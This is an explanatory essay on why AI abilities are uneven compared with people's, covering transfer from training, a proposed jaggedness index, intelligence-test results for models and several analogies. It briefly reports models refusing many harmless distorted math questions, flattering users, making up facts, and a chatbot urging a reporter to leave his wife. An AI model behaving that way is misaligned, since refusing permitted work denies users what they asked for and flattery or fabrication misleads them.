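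Ziheng Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model tries. They compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. In equal-sized samples, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy that the original model had not used in 16 attempts, though it might have with more attempts. On this account, a model that learns to favor algebra on mathematics problems will also favor it elsewhere, so it will get better at tasks that suit algebra and worse at others. This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that practice carries over only to tasks with shared elements.

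Some abilities benefit from almost any training. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 problems from each of six areas. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other areas. They made large gains on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do only when trained on those tasks. This is probably because the models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so a little training of any kind helped them use what they knew. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from training a small model on ordinary chat requests, using another model to score its responses. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% it reached after training on mathematics.

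The transfer was weaker in the other direction. Training on mathematics, which has checkable answers, raised the small model's score for open-ended conversation from 4% to 30%, but training on chat requests raised it to 61%.

In other experiments, training on one subject helped or hurt performance in others in ways that are hard to predict from the subject alone. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code hurt performance in mathematics, while training on logic puzzles helped mathematics but hurt coding. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics brought limited gains elsewhere and made the largest models worse at a logic puzzle. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped the other subjects more than training on those subjects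 helped mathematics.

Including more text on one subject in a model's training data can also leave less room for others. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with and without computer code, using the same total amount of text. The models trained on code were much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics. Mathematical text raised scores in competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered them by 17% on a test of predicting what a program does. Code may not itself harm mathematical reasoning, since it replaced other text that might have helped more. Both versions of the training data also included material that mixes code with explanations, which Zhao and colleagues suspect produced the benefits that earlier researchers credited to code. The trade-off resembles the one that investment theory proposes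 for students' time.

These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, which companies train on many subjects at once. Training on many subjects seems to help. In Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues' study, a model trained on all six areas usually did at least as well in each area as a model trained on that area alone, though its training also included six times as many problems.

### How much data do a child and a model get?

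Zhao and colleagues' collection contains about 10 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, or roughly 7.5 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. Someone who heard one word every second, day and night, for 18 years would hear about 570 million words, 13,000 times fewer. A child actually hears about 100 million words by the early teens, which is the limit set by the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of language. Zhao and colleagues' collection is 75,000 times larger than that.

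This comparison is unfair because the child has two other advantages. A child sees, touches and moves things all day, and can test guesses about them. A child's brain also starts with wiring rules that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. Zador therefore suggests that training an artificial network combines the roles of evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name as "supervised learning". Mineault and colleagues note that teenagers learn to drive in a dozen hours, but those teenagers have already spent years watching traffic and controlling their own bodies.

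Evolution can't have supplied the missing words, though. The genome holds less than 1 gigabyte, while the 14 billion weights of a model like Qwen3-14B take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. People probably inherit a brain that learns certain things quickly from little data, but no one inherits French vocabulary or the rules of algebra.

Models and people have different strengths partly because they learn from different data. A model can get thousands of lifetimes of practice in every subject that people write about, so it can know more law, chemistry and Portuguese than any one person has time to learn. A child gets years of practice at handling objects, which no collection of text can replace.

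### Which causes do the three processes share?

Evolution, development and training all involve competition for limited resources and a link between demand and improvement. They only partly share the other causes of even or uneven abilities.

| Cause | Evolution | Development | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Energy for growing and running a brain | Hours in a day | Computing power and space in the data |
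| More demand, more improvement | Problems that affect survival in the niche | Things a child often does or studies | Common text and checkable problems |
| Improving one ability affects others | Shared wiring rules may affect several abilities | Probably mutual support, at least between some abilities | Help between some subjects, harm between others |
| Learner chooses its experiences | No | Often | Very little, since developers choose the text and problems |
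| Learning mainly from recorded text | No | No, though school adds some | Yes |
| Failure at one essential ability ruins the result | Yes | Partly, because other people can help | No |

Developers can do something about the last row. Shu and Wei suggest adding separate training objectives for neglected abilities, so that a model can't get a good score by ignoring them. Competition also gives companies some reason to improve weak abilities, because customers may abandon a model that keeps failing at something they need. But this pressure is much weaker than an animal's need to survive, since a customer can use a model for programming and do the laundry without it.

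Companies also have to notice a weakness before they can fix it, whereas natural selection acts against a fatal weakness in animals without anyone testing for it. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released three models in late 2025. Most of the tests covered abilities such as planning and logical reasoning, and very few covered changing strategy or understanding other people.

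## Is AI more uneven than a person?

On a standard intelligence test, language models from 2024 were far more uneven than people. No one seems to have collected the data to check whether this is still true of the newest models, though researchers have proposed several ways to measure unevenness.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose summarizing a model's unevenness in a single number, based on its z-score for each task with people as the norm group. Some models are so far ahead of people at some tasks that one enormous z-score could swamp the others, so they clip each one at a limit C, such as 3:

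z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

With C = 3, a z-score of 8 becomes 3 and a z-score of −5 becomes −3. The clipped scores form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √((1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − m)²)

Here N is the number of tasks and m is the average of the clipped scores. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. The table gives the full example, which uses the mathematics competition and visual puzzles mentioned earlier.

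| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Newer models have replaced both of these, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The index fell because Gemini improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. But it had little room to improve at mathematics, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of about 0.47.

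Morris and colleagues define a model with the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses as smooth, with a J of zero. But Ana's own J is 0.77, the SD of her five z-scores. A model with a J above zero therefore isn't necessarily more uneven than an individual person.

### The same index for people

To compare the two Gemini models with individual people, suppose that people's scores on the two tests follow bell curves and correlate at r = 0.45. The difference between a person's two z-scores then has an SD of √(2 × (1 − 0.45)), or about 1.05. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its direction, is 0.80 SDs, so the average person's J is

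0.80 × 1.05 / 2 ≈ 0.42

About 1 person in 240 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a J of 1.50. About 1 in 12, or two students in a class of 25, would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, which has a J of 0.91.

This illustrative calculation has serious weaknesses. It uses only two tasks, and the correlation between them is an assumption. About 1 person in 30 would reach 1.50 if the tasks were uncorrelated, but only about 1 in 10,000 would if they correlated at 0.7.

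The norms also come from different groups. The mathematics test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which students can take only if they reach a cutoff score in an earlier competition (Areteem, *AIME Cutoffs and AMC 10/12 Awards*). The puzzle norms come from online workers recruited for *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024). The calculation treats these two groups as one population that took both tests.

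A less obvious problem is that the SD for the puzzles measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, while a z-score requires a measure of how much people differ in ability. LeGris and colleagues gave each person five puzzles, calculated the success rate for each puzzle, and reported that these rates averaged 64.2% with an SD of 22.8 points. About 34% of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none, so individual scores must have had an SD of at least 33 points. Some of that spread is luck, because five puzzles are a short test.

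In the next table, I recalculate J under other choices and give the share of people who would be at least as uneven, still assuming a correlation of 0.45. LeGris and colleagues allowed three attempts at each puzzle, and people's success rate on the first attempt was only 47.8%. For the last two rows, I assume that ordinary adults would average 1 out of 15 on the AIME with an SD of 1.5.

| Choice | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | People at least as uneven | J, Gemini 3 Pro | People at least as uneven |
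|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.4% | 0.91 | 8% |
| People's first attempt at each puzzle | 1.14 | 3% | 0.56 | 29% |
| SD of 33 points for the puzzles | 1.35 | 1% | 0.98 | 6% |
| Ordinary adults as the norm for mathematics | 2.01 | 0.01% | 1.26 | 2% |
| Ordinary adults, without clipping | 4.58 | Practically no one | 4.18 | Practically no one |

Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be about as uneven as many ordinary people or more uneven than anyone alive, depending on choices unrelated to the model. Clipping matters most when the norm group finds a test nearly impossible, because the z-score then depends mainly on where the researchers set the limit.

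Access to tools can also change the answer. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, although both normally use tools such as calculators and search engines. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test an AI system with its built-in tools and give people the same ones. They acknowledge that this can spoil a test. For example, if a system can search the internet, questions about historical events measure its search ability rather than its memory.

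### Models on an intelligence test

The Wechsler test avoids the problem of mismatched norms because all its subtests have norms from the same representative sample. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted 11 subtests of the adult version for six models from 2024. They left out the subtests that require drawing or handling objects, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The table shows the models' index scores, which average 100 in people, and the J calculated from their 11 subtest scores.

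| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 2.18 |

If tests correlate at 0.45, the scatter formula gives the average person a J of about 0.69 on 11 subtests. This is higher than on two tests because J tends to grow with the number of tests. Even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's J of 2.18, you wouldn't expect anyone in the world to have one that high. The bell curve is unreliable at such extremes, but changing the assumed correlation could hardly close a gap this large.

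The gap between a model's best and worst subtests is less unusual. It was about 6 SDs for each model, and one healthy adult in Schretlen and colleagues' study had a gap of 6.1 SDs, though across 32 scores. But a single very low score can produce a gap that large, whereas GPT-4 Turbo scored at or near the bottom of the scale on four subtests and at or near the top on five.

How uneven GPT-4o looks still depends on the choice of tasks. All four of its weak subtests used pictures. On the other seven, its J was 0.53, compared with about 0.66 for the average person. It looks more even than a person here partly because it reached the maximum score on five of the seven, which hides any differences among those five.

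It is also unclear whether the subtests measure the same things in a model as in a person. Repeating digits is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind, but a language model can refer back to the digits in its input. The models may also have seen similar questions in training.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder tests and gave them to newer models. The table compares the oldest and newest Gemini models on five of the nine tests.

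| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition of a word | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2% | 97.4% |
| The same kind of puzzles in pictures | 30.8% | 97.4% |
| Completing visual patterns | 28.9% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 79.6% |

They describe the models' visual organization as "largely stagnant", but the score for finding missing parts rose by more than 26 points. The weakest abilities have clearly improved since 2024. However, these tests have no human norms, so we can't calculate a J comparable with people's. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored perfectly on all four memory tests, so its profile probably looks flatter than it is.

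### Profiles without individual people

Other researchers have published broader profiles of AI, but none shows how much the same scores vary within individual people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They score AI out of 10 on each of ten abilities. GPT-4 got 27 points in total and GPT-5 got 57. GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 4 for working memory, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

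The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose slightly, from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. By this measure the newer model was more uneven, whereas Gemini became more even in the two-task example. But each ability is capped at 10 points, so the scale doesn't show how far a model surpasses people. The well-educated adult has a flat profile by definition, but many real adults would probably lose points on some abilities.

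In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues aimed to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They took about 19,500 questions from existing text-based tests and had two language models rate how much each question demands of various abilities. They then estimated each tested model's competence on eight dimensions from the questions it got right and wrong. The six models they tested, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles of very similar shape. On average, the models scored 5.6 for factual knowledge and 4.1 for social understanding, but 2.0 for planning actions and 0.3 for keeping track of objects that are out of sight.

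These numbers resemble Ana's raw scores more than her z-scores. Each dimension has its own scale, and Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level-4 demand on one ability is as hard as a level-4 demand on another. The common shape may therefore come partly from the scales. Prunty and colleagues suggest testing people on the same questions in future work, which would show how much of the shape comes from the scales.

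Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to put all abilities on one human scale. If a share p of the world's population could answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in 10 could answer a level-1 question and one in 100 could answer a level-2 question. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability. Their data come from tests that particular groups have taken, so they ask a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, given differences in age, schooling and so on. On the resulting scales, AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

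This is a sensible way to choose a norm group, though the worldwide success rates are a language model's estimates. It also can't show how uneven individual people are. If 10% of people can solve a hard geometry problem and 10% can correct a difficult sentence, the two groups could be the same people or entirely different people. Individuals would be much more uneven in the second case, but the levels would be the same.

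Comparisons with human averages can be especially misleading, because averages don't show how uneven any one person is. *RAIL* (2026) reports scores for audio models and human listeners on five abilities, including reasoning and memory for sounds. The human averages ranged from 56% to 69%, while one model, Step Audio R1, ranged from 28% to 84%.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and 36 people on tasks such as judging one's own confidence and working out what someone else believes. It concludes that human performance is "tightly clustered" while models are dispersed. On an average task, the best and worst models were 45.3 points apart, compared with 9.4 points for people. But the human figure is the gap between the highest and lowest averages of three groups of 12 people. If individual people varied as much as individual models, and the three groups had the same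 underlying ability, the expected range would be 3.64 standard deviations for the 18 models and only 0.49 for the three group averages, a ratio of about seven. The observed ratio was 4.8. The result therefore gives no reason to think that people vary less than models, and it doesn't measure unevenness within a person.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison needs many people who each take all the tasks the models take. Researchers could then calculate J for each person and see what share of people are as uneven as a given model, ideally among people with a similar average score.

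The tasks should also be hard enough that neither people nor models get the maximum score, and new enough that the models haven't trained on them. People and models should have the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. Researchers should test both more than once, because luck makes people's scores more uneven, and models can give different answers to the same question.

Choosing the tasks is harder. Researchers could fix the list in advance, to avoid picking tasks that make AI look especially good or bad, and report J for several lists. They should be careful about combining tasks under human labels such as "working memory". In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found that grouping the tasks by human ability predicted results no more reliably than grouping them at random. An average over one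 of these groups could therefore hide large gaps between its tasks.

Burnell and colleagues' proposal meets many of these requirements. They want to test ten abilities with unpublished questions and compare each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's profile would show the percentage of people it beats at each ability. The profiles they have published so far are hypothetical.

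They point out that a system above the human median on all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard (about 1 in 13 if the abilities correlate at 0.45). Like most people, a system that falls short on one or two of the abilities has a weakness that may matter in practice.

Li and colleagues may already have some of the necessary data. Each of their 36 participants could complete the same 153 questions within five hours, so it should be possible to calculate J for each participant and compare it with the J values of the 18 models. A sample of 36 is too small to show how rare an extreme profile is, but it would give a first estimate of the ordinary human range on those tasks.

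## Where does the comparison with people and animals break down?

The comparison with people and animals is most likely to mislead when someone uses it to predict what an AI system will do next. "People are uneven too" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The comparison with people and animals can mean that AI's unevenness is unremarkable. Showing this requires knowing how uneven individual people are on the same tests. Healthy adults often have gaps of about three standard deviations between their scores, so some unevenness is normal. But the language models of 2024 had far more scatter on an intelligence test than almost any person, so they were unusually uneven.

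The comparison can also mean that AI's unevenness is similar in kind to ours. For that to be true, problems that are hard for people should usually be hard for AI, and skills that go together in people should go together in AI.

The most ambitious claim is that what we know about people and animals predicts how AI will fail or improve. To test this, someone has to make the prediction before seeing the AI's results. The prediction should also be more accurate than one based only on how developers trained the system.

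A model's abilities could be exactly as uneven as Ana's, and it could still fail where no person would. People often defend the modest claim that everyone has weaknesses, but then act as if a model's weaknesses were like a person's. For example, if a model drafts excellent contracts, a manager may trust it to copy the client's name correctly because a good lawyer would.

### The savant

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls language models "savant systems" because they far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts, tell users what they want to hear and repeat stereotypes from their training data. In early 2023, a Microsoft chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife.

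Schneider uses the comparison to warn against waiting for humanlike AI, because many people expect AI to match humans at everything before it surpasses them. A savant system could instead overcome its weaknesses and become superintelligent without ever having had a human pattern of abilities, since developers have no reason to remove a superhuman skill just to make a system more like a person.

The comparison does hold for how some abilities are learned, which Schneider doesn't discuss. Many calendar savants seem to have learned the calendar's structure from examples, without being able to state its rules, and language models learn grammar in much the same way. The savant RN was good at dates within his own lifetime but bad at earlier ones, though he could have worked out the earlier ones with a simple rule. This resembles a model that does well on familiar material and badly on material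 just outside it.

The differences are larger. A savant usually has one or two outstanding skills, whereas a language model has broad knowledge of law, chemistry, history and dozens of languages. Other people can learn most savant skills with practice, but nobody could learn to write ten pages in seconds. The weaknesses on Schneider's list also differ from a savant's disability. Models learn to flatter, for instance, because users reward it in training. Schneider notes that companies made erratic behavior rarer with further training, which is not how a lifelong developmental condition works.

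In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider's warning but point out that many autistic people object to the word "savant". They prefer Joseph Straus's view that unusual skills are part of normal human variation. If he is right, the word explains little even about people, so it is unlikely to explain much about AI.

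### The student who only drills

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, compares models to a student who has practiced one thing too much. He was trying to explain how a model that does so well on hard tests can introduce a second bug when asked to fix one in a program, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. The first practices for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The second practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem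 they can find and then generate more.

Research on expertise supports part of this. Steve Faloon learned to repeat about 80 digits but could still repeat only six consonants. Sutskever also suspects that developers unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests they plan to report, which would improve test scores more than everyday work.

But Max's drilling isn't what gives Lena better prospects. Suppose that a competition score is the sum of general programming ability and gains from practice, and that both students score 3 SDs above average. If practice added 2.5 SDs for Max and 0.5 for Lena, then

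Max's ability = 3 − 2.5 = 0.5

Lena's ability = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5

Lena will probably do better than Max at a task that neither has practiced, because she was more able to begin with. So a high score is weaker evidence of wider ability when someone has trained hard for that test, which is a good reason to be careful with AI test results. But the story doesn't show that heavy training makes a mind narrow, because practice didn't make Max worse at anything.

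The analogy works less well outside competitions. Max has one specialty and is otherwise an ordinary adult who can follow a conversation and pack a suitcase. A model has trained on thousands of subjects and has no ordinary life. Patel suggested that the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, is like getting 10,000 hours of practice in everything without the effort. Sutskever replied that he didn't think this stage had a human analogue. If he is right, knowing what Max is like outside competitions tells us little about the model.

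Sutskever claims more broadly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation. Since people still learn these subjects from far less data than models need, he concluded that people must have a better way of learning. This is plausible, though he gave no measurements. Even if he is right, models need not remain uneven, because a model that learns slowly can still become good at most things with enough data. In November 2026 an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, so training can carry over to at least some problems that no one had solved before.

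### The animal and the ghost

Andrej Karpathy rejects the comparison with animals. *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn this so quickly by twitching its muscles at random and seeing what worked, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on a vast amount of text. Karpathy calls this training "our crappy evolution" and its product a ghost, an imperfect imitation of people made from their documents.

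Zebras and models both start with abilities they didn't acquire through their own trial and error. What animals and models are good at also depends on what shaped them. Nutcrackers remember places well because they live on buried seeds, and models are good at mathematics partly because programs can check the answers.

Patel questioned the parallel when he interviewed Karpathy for *AGI is still a decade away*. Patel said that evolution mostly gives an animal a way to learn, whereas text gives a model knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the point was subtle but thought that by predicting text, a model picks up both facts and general methods for finding and continuing patterns. He suspected that the facts sometimes hold models back, because they rely on what they remember when they should work something out.

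The bigger difference is in the consequences of failure, as Karpathy argues in *The space of minds*. A single weakness can kill an animal, but a model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" stays in use. This suggests that AI will have gaps wherever neither training nor customers penalize them. The prediction is useful, but it comes from looking at how companies build AI, and animals serve only as a contrast.

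Some people try to predict AI's gaps from evolution, expecting AI to struggle longest with the skills our ancestors needed most. Artificial Analysis's robot test, in which no language model got any laundry into the washing machine, seems to support them. But Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that AI has steadily caught up with people at recognizing faces, producing language and working out what others think, all of which mattered to our ancestors. He sees no reason why scientific judgment should be different, and suggests that selling business software might be harder for AI than repeating Einstein's discoveries.

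Karpathy isn't sure that ghosts will stay ghosts. Further training might make them more like animals, or the two might remain as different as planes and birds. Birds and planes both depend on lift, so studying birds can teach an engineer something about wings, but nothing about jet engines. Research on animals may likewise help with AI where both face the same constraint, such as limited resources, but mislead where they don't.

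### Does one skill predict another?

Melanie Mitchell's argument is a more direct challenge to the comparison, because it concerns what a test score means. A school that hires someone with a mathematics degree doesn't check whether they can add, because people with one skill usually have similar skills. In The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI, because those who design tests for people assume that no test-taker has memorized a large part of the internet.

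She gives several examples of high scores that didn't reflect the expected skill. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones. An image program that seemed to recognize skin cancer was partly recognizing rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant growths. Other models solved problems but failed when researchers reworded them. This last kind of failure is the most damaging, because it means that solving a problem doesn't predict solving the same problem in different words.

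Her picture of people is a little too flattering. M, the young coconut seller in Recife, could multiply 35 by 4 at the stall but not on paper. Irrelevant numbers can also mislead people. In a French study from 1979, researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Most calculated an answer, such as 36. The difference is that teachers can often explain why children do this. School problems nearly always have a numerical answer, and children learn to produce one.

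Mitchell's picture of AI is also incomplete. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, much as people do. But larger models tended to do better overall, so part of this pattern resembles the way most skills improve together as children grow. The pattern also doesn't show whether a model that solves a problem is likely to solve a slightly different version of it, which is Mitchell's main concern.

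The best-known evidence for that worry is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the study behind her kiwi problem. It turned 100 grade-school problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on the typical new version, perhaps because some of the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered it the most, by up to 65%, and showing the models solved examples with similar distractions didn't fix the problem.

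The best models were already less fragile in some respects. GPT-4o's scores, for example, hardly changed with new names and numbers. GPT-4o and o1-preview were among the newest models in the study, and both are now more than two years old. More recently, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) tries to find which parts of a model are responsible when an irrelevant clause causes a wrong answer. But such work needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it is weak evidence about the leading commercial systems.

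*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) ran a tougher test on newer models. It distorted the text of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, it reversed the order of the words, inserted "not not" before adjectives, or alternated the words of two different problems. Each question included instructions for undoing the distortion.

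The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading models at the time, handled most of the distortions. Claude 4.6 Opus failed differently, by refusing to answer many of the questions. The five models that anyone can download did much worse. Their accuracy fell by as much as 54% on average and by 100% on some distortions. A limit on answer length may have caused some of that drop, since Golikov and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong. They describe the distortions as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but didn't compare the models with people.

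Mitchell's examples are true of the models in the studies she cites, but strange wording alone no longer reliably makes the best models fail. No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of late 2026 on problems like the kiwi one. Her more general point doesn't depend on the result of such a test. Psychologists can draw conclusions about a person's other abilities from a test score because they have spent a century checking what such scores predict in people, and researchers have to do that checking again for AI.

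### Strange intelligence and shared blind spots

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that AI fails in ways that people don't, but they dispute what this proves. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in different environments by using information. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One formula might give a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable one would give a very different number.

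They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange". An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, by behaving as we do, or inwardly, by working as we do. For example, when Golikov and colleagues gave the downloadable models several unrelated problems in a row, the models did worse on the last one. Outwardly this looks like tiredness, but it seems to happen because the earlier solutions remain in the model's input and draw its attention away from the current problem.

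Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is programs that recognize images. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labeled it correctly now gets it absurdly wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were, but the programs were using a nonhuman method that worked on most photographs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show broad ability either.

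People have blind spots too. In one optical illusion, two equal lines seem to have different lengths because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other inward. The lines still look unequal after you measure them. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, nobody treats this as evidence that people lack general intelligence, even though the error might seem silly to a being that the illusion didn't fool.

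Such mistakes are easy to overlook because almost everyone makes them, and an error that all people share can't lower anyone's z-score. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* says writers usually draw human ability as a circle and AI as an irregular blob that spreads over it. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew both as spiky stars. The essay suggests that people would look hopeless to a bat because they walk into walls in the dark.

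This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human abilities are smooth. But shared blind spots do less harm than strange ones, because people have had thousands of years to find ways to compensate for them. We use rulers because we misjudge lengths, and written records because we forget. Coey worries that AI may have gaps that our institutions were never designed to handle. His example is a system that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging why someone is asking. Such a gap could be much more dangerous than a human one, even if it were no larger.

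The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths gives a reason to expect more than one kind of intelligence. In a 2020 article, he traced many features of human thought to three limits. People have only one lifetime to learn, one brain to think with, and slow ways of passing on what they know, such as speech. These limits favor learning quickly from few examples and breaking problems into parts. A computer system can have far more data and processing power, and developers can copy what it has learned directly to another machine. Because it faces different problems, there is no reason to expect it to develop the same strengths as people in the same order.

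Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when they apply this argument to people. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills are only weakly related, but people's scores on different mental tests correlate fairly well, and g is a useful summary of them. A better argument is that g may not summarize the abilities of a system that learned differently.

### The human floor

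Employers can safely assume that almost any adult who can do skilled work can also remember what happened yesterday and notice that a room is on fire. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make the same mistakes. According to Coey, every model so far makes basic errors on some tasks, even as the best performance keeps improving. People who judge AI by its worst results therefore see slower progress than those who judge it by its best.

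Some adults lack basic abilities that most people have, such as reading or recognizing faces. People also choose jobs that suit them, so their colleagues rarely see what they can't do. Leading language models have shared abilities too. All of them can write clear prose in many languages, which hardly any person can do.

Coey adds that a system's worst ability is a misleading measure of its progress. If AI is very uneven, then by the time its weakest skill reaches the human level, most of its other skills will be far above that level. This is a good reason to take AI seriously before its weakest skill catches up, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know now which basic task the model will get wrong.

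### Knowing when to ask for help

People can make up for a weakness they know about. Someone who spells badly can ask a friend to check a letter. Sutskever gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, who senses at once how badly they are driving and improves without a teacher scoring every turn. Mitchell says AI models lack a sense of when to be confident.

A simple model from Coey shows how much this matters. Suppose a job has three tasks and succeeds only if all three tasks succeed. The table gives made-up chances of success for a person and an AI system.

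| Who does the work | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| AI alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AI, with the person doing task 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| AI, with the person doing task 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The AI system is worse than the person at the whole job, but the two together do much better than either alone if the person takes over the right task. If the person takes over the wrong one, the result is worse than if the AI had done everything.

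People are not especially good at recognizing their own weaknesses either. M wrote down 200 for the price of four coconuts, apparently without noticing that it was wrong. An AI system also doesn't have to identify its own weaknesses if someone else can. A company can measure how often a model succeeds at each kind of task and give people the kinds it often fails at. This works when the failures fall into recognizable categories, such as tasks involving pictures, but not when a model solves one problem and fails at a nearly identical one.

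Models can also use tools to compensate, as people use calculators, but a tool helps only if it addresses the weakness that causes the errors. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a model on grade-school math problems with changed names and numbers. Having the model write a program to calculate the answer was the least robust method. The model could already do the arithmetic, and when it misunderstood a problem, the computer carried out the wrong calculation.

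### Many copies of one mind

Two people with the same job have different weaknesses, so one can often catch what the other misses. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of serious errors. If p is that share and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A gap in a model's abilities can affect every office that uses the model, while a person's would affect only one. Correlated gaps also make a second reviewer less useful. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1% of errors. That share rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% with a correlation of 1, where the second reviewer adds nothing.

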